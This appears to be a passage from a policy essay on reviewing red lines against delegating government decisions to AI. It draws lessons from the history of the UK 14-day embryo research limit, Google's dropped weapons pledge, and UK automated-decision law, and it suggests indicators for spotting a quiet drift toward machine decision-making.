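The simplest device is a fixed review date. France's 2021 bioethics law requires parliament to re-examine the whole law within seven years, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the next update might mean for embryo research. French parliaments have tended to finish these reviews late. The 1994 legislation called for a review within five years, and parliament finished it in 2004. The next review took seven years instead of five, and the one after that took ten instead of seven. The old limits stayed in force during the delays, so no protection was lost. Under a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless parliament renews it, the same delays would have ended the limits without a vote.

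Another safeguard is to require a supermajority to repeal a red line. This works where a constitution can bind the legislature, but Britain's parliament can undo its own rules by a simple majority. Under a 2011 Act, an early election needed the support of two thirds of MPs. In 2019 the government failed to get that many votes, so Parliament passed a short new Act by simple majority to hold the election.

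A third option is to send the question back to an assembly. The original members would remember their reasons but might defend their own work, so it is usually better to draw new members. The result then depends partly on who is drawn. Suppose a new assembly reviews the line every five years, and its votes are like a random sample of what the public would think after the same sessions.

| Rule at each review | If 60% of the public supports the line: chance of losing it within five reviews | If 60% opposes it: chance of removing it at the next review |
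|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless 21 of 40 vote to renew | 50% | 93% |
| Stays unless 21 of 40 vote to repeal | 32% | 87% |
| Stays unless 27 of 40 vote to repeal | 0.2% | 21% |
| Stays unless 101 of 200 vote to repeal | About 1% | Over 99% |

Under the renewal rule, the line has an even chance of disappearing within 25 years even if the public never changes its mind. Requiring two thirds for repeal nearly removes that risk, but usually also keeps a line that most people have come to oppose. A larger assembly handles both cases well, so a commissioner with money for a review should probably spend it on more members.

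The last device is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the red line. The ministry should have to address the members' reason for adopting the limit, for example by showing that everyone who is refused could still get an explanation from someone accountable. If it only had to show that its machine makes fewer mistakes than officials, the red line would be just an accuracy standard. The ministry can address the members' reasons only if the members wrote them down.

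These devices work well together. For benefits, it would be sensible to have a large, newly drawn assembly review the limit every five years or so, and to keep the limit in force until parliament repeals it in a recorded vote.

### How a committee arrived at 14 days

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory shows how a line can last for decades and then come up for review. A US government report proposed it in 1979, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, but its influence comes mostly from Britain. In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 on the new techniques.

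*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes an archival tally of the Warnock Committee's post, with 284 letters against experiments on embryos and only eight in support of IVF. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes development as continuous, with no single stage after which research must end, but adds that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The committee had several proposals to choose from.

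| Proposed limit | Who or what supported it |
|---|---|
| Start of implantation in the womb, about day 5 or 6 | Some groups that gave evidence |
| End of implantation, about day 11 or 12 | The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians, among others |
| Day 14 | The British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because early neural development begins then |
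| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The argument that only pain matters, since the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close then |

The members settled on a point just before the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so they could treat the streak as the start of an individual. But they wrote the limit as 14 days, which anyone can count. Warnock told Franklin and a colleague in 2008 that a developmental stage would have been "disputable", because another scientist could always propose a more important stage or say that a particular embryo was developing late.

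Members could accept this without agreeing about embryos. Three of them opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it. Warnock had no objection to experiments at any stage, according to an internal memo that Franklin quotes, but she probably recognised that public feeling required a cut-off.

### Why a partly arbitrary number held

Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, with the streak as an alternative end point if it appears earlier. It helped that the rule was clear, that breaking it was a crime, and that for many years nobody could break it. Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022) points out that for most of the limit's history nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the research, called the early limit "in one sense theoretical"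 in its discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022).

The ethicist Anna Smajdor goes further. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint or just a symbol of what the public would accept. She is right that it barely restricted scientists at first. It was still useful then, because it gave a nervous public a reason to tolerate research before day 14. Since 2016, scientists have obeyed the rule even though it has limited their work.

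In a 1983 paper, the committee's staff had warned members that a cut-off based on how long embryos could survive in the laboratory might fall to "a breakthrough in technology". The committee gave a reason for its cut-off that did not depend on laboratory skill, so the breakthrough led people to reconsider the cut-off but did not settle whether it should change.

### What reopened it

In 2016, British and American teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. According to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*, the embryos could have survived longer, but the researchers had to destroy them. Warnock opposed an extension at the time. She wanted scientists to study days 7 to 14 first and give the public time to understand the work, according to *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, the Progress Educational Trust's account of a conference talk she gave to the fertility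 charity.

Pressure to extend the 14-day limit grew anyway. Scientists want to study the weeks after day 14, when many congenital conditions arise, but tissue from miscarriages and abortions is available only from about day 28. The international stem-cell research society relaxed its guideline in 2021. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit. In 2024 Britain's regulator, the HFEA, recommended allowing applications for up to 28 days, case by case, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

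In a public dialogue, 70 people spent 15 hours on the subject, and most supported extending or modifying the rule in some way, BBC Science Focus reported. But an embryo research programme with an interest in the answer had commissioned the dialogue. The HFEA was not neutral either. According to Right To Life UK, a campaign group, the regulator used its consultation on fertility law to argue for removing the 14-day limit.

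A larger dialogue followed in 2025 and 2026. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, many of them underrepresented in such debates, and a summit of about 100 people who broadly reflected the population. The summit met six times and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith. Organisers did not ask participants to vote on the options. Participants disagreed about whether to move the limit, but most wanted a fixed limit in law, and they named sentience and the ability to feel pain as a red line.

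The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body that had helped commission the dialogue, published its conclusions on 8 December. It recommends an upper limit of 30 days for growing human embryos in the lab, and each research team would have to justify the number of days it needs. Its working group also considered 56 days. That limit had less public support than 30 days, according to the Chinese news report *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026).

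The reason for the line has changed along with the number of days. In 1984 the committee based the line on when an individual begins, while the participants in 2026 were more concerned about pain. The strictest pain-based limit the committee considered would have stopped research a few days before the neural tube began to close. The new proposal extends to day 30, partly so that researchers can watch the tube close. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that an embryo at that stage is still far from being able to feel pain. If he is right, the new limit respects the participants' red line, but it allows experiments that someone applying the pain argument cautiously would have ruled out in 1984.

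Smajdor objects that people heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated. This is a criticism of the procedure, and organisers could meet much of it by having someone independent report on how earlier promises turned out. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist whom Xu quotes, argues that new knowledge cannot by itself justify crossing an ethical boundary, since nobody may destroy part of a volunteer's brain for science, even with consent. His argument would be decisive if an embryo at day 20 had the same moral standing as that volunteer, but that is the question in dispute.

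The legal limit is still 14 days. Only parliament can change it, and lawmakers have not said whether they will. PoliticsHome notes that parliament has updated the Act only once in 35 years.

### What carries over to delegated decisions

An assembly on delegation could, like the committee, base its red line on a reason that does not depend on what technology can currently do. It could also use a countable limit where one exists. "An official must read the file first" is easier to check than "an official must be meaningfully involved". A review of automated refusals would also face Smajdor's problem, because the accuracy figures would come mainly from the ministry and its supplier. The assembly should ask what the ministry promised for its last computer system and what that system delivered.

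The embryo limit differs from a limit on AI in many other ways. An inspector can check the 14-day limit by looking at the dates in a few licensed laboratories. It is harder to check whether officials still decide claims themselves, because there are thousands of them and no date marks when one stops. People also had about 26 years to get used to the 14-day limit before anyone could grow an embryo that long, whereas a limit on AI may block a product already on sale. And the patients who might benefit from research after day 14 are unknown, while a wrongly refused applicant is an identifiable person with rent to pay.

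A red line on delegating decisions to AI is easier to review than a limit on embryo research. Scientists would have to grow an embryo for 20 days to find out what they could learn from it, but a ministry can test an AI system before delegating any decisions to it. It can run the system on closed files, which affects no one, and compare its answers with the officials'.

### Limits that someone chose to loosen

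Google made its promise in response to an outcry in 2018 over its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reports that the promises appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

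On 4 February 2025 Google deleted that passage. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025). In its new principles, Google replaced the prohibition with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with international law and human rights (quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

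Hassabis and Manyika's argument is worth answering, because a democracy without good weapons may lose to a dictatorship that has them. But the same argument could have been made in 2018, and Google had no procedure for testing it. The company did not have to hold a review or a vote, or give notice, before changing the pledge. The pledge was only partly about delegation, since it covered weapons that a person fires as well as those that select their own targets.

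After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions, then openly loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most such decisions are now allowed if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An automated refusal of a claim based on the applicant's income would therefore face a weaker rule than one based on her illness.

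Parliament debated and passed this change, so it has a much stronger democratic basis than Google's. Supporters can argue that a right to reach a person protects people well enough while allowing faster decisions. But many people never use such a right, as the backcasting exercise found. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated only if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and it lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Both houses of parliament must approve those regulations but normally cannot amend them. A later government could therefore move the line a long way by changing the definition.

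### When nobody votes

A limit can also remain in the rules after officials have stopped making the decisions. In a hypothetical benefits office, officials spend the first year reading each file before they look at the machine's proposal. In the second year, a redesign puts the proposal at the top of the screen. In the third, accepting it takes one click, while departing from it requires a written explanation. Experienced officials later retire, and the office doesn't replace them because the work now goes faster. By the fifth year the machine is making the decisions, although no minister approved this and every step had a sensible purpose.

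An outsider can watch for it with a few figures, each of which can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing exceptions | The share of cases that fall under an exception, year by year | New kinds of claim |
| Shorter review times | Officials' hours divided by the number of cases | Simpler cases or better-organised files |
| Falling staff numbers | How many people may decide a case, and how many have ever done so without the machine | Fewer claims |
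| No recorded refusals of the machine's proposals | How often officials depart from a proposal, and in which direction | A machine that is hardly ever wrong |

If an office has 100,000 cases a year and 31 officials who each work 1,600 hours, they have about half an hour for each case. If the number of officials later falls to ten and the caseload stays the same, they have under ten minutes, even if the ministry says they review each case carefully. An auditor can calculate this from a budget and an annual report.

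Because one sign proves little, two in the same year could trigger a review before the fixed date. The planted cases and provisional decisions described earlier would then show whether officials were still judging for themselves. The office also needs to record its figures before it starts using the machine, so that reviewers can tell what has changed.

### When the machine is plainly better

A red line is hardest to review when it works as intended but keeping it has become very harmful. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5,000 of 100,000 eligible applicants a year, and tests on closed files show that a new AI system would wrongly refuse 500. Keeping the red line would mean 4,500 more wrongful refusals a year.

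An assembly reviewing a red line should hear a figure for what would be lost by keeping it, and so should the people who would bear that loss. Members cannot responsibly decide whether society should still have the line without knowing this. Those who have to obey the line must still apply it whatever the expected benefit, so a caseworker may not set it aside because today's claim looks easy.

Whether better accuracy alone justifies reopening a red line depends on why the members drew it. If they feared wrongful or irreversible refusals, it clearly does, because it removes most or all of the reason for the limit, provided that someone other than the supplier ran the tests and looked for rare, very large failures as well as average performance. If they wanted someone to answer for each refusal, a more accurate machine changes little, but a new arrangement might justify reopening it, such as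 having an official who contacts every refused applicant within a day and can reverse the decision. If they wanted applicants to have the respect of a human hearing, the relevant evidence would come from people who have recently dealt with both a machine and an official. Better accuracy would not justify reopening a limit based on concerns about who holds public power or about preserving officials' skills.

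For some decisions, "plainly better" may have no clear meaning. Nobody can establish that seven years was the correct prison sentence in the way an auditor can establish that an applicant met an income limit. When people claim that a machine sentences better, they usually mean that it is more consistent or better at predicting reoffending. Those are real advantages, but a court might get them in other ways.

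Before giving up the line, the members should also ask whether they can get most of the benefit without crossing it. The benefits rule forbids a machine to refuse a claim, but a machine could still check the officials' refusals for likely mistakes and send those to a second official. If the machine found 4,500 of the 5,000 wrongful refusals and the second officials corrected 80 percent of those, 1,400 would remain. Keeping the line would then mean 900 extra wrongful refusals a year instead of 4,500. The members should base their vote on the figure of 900, though some would still think it too high, and they might be right.
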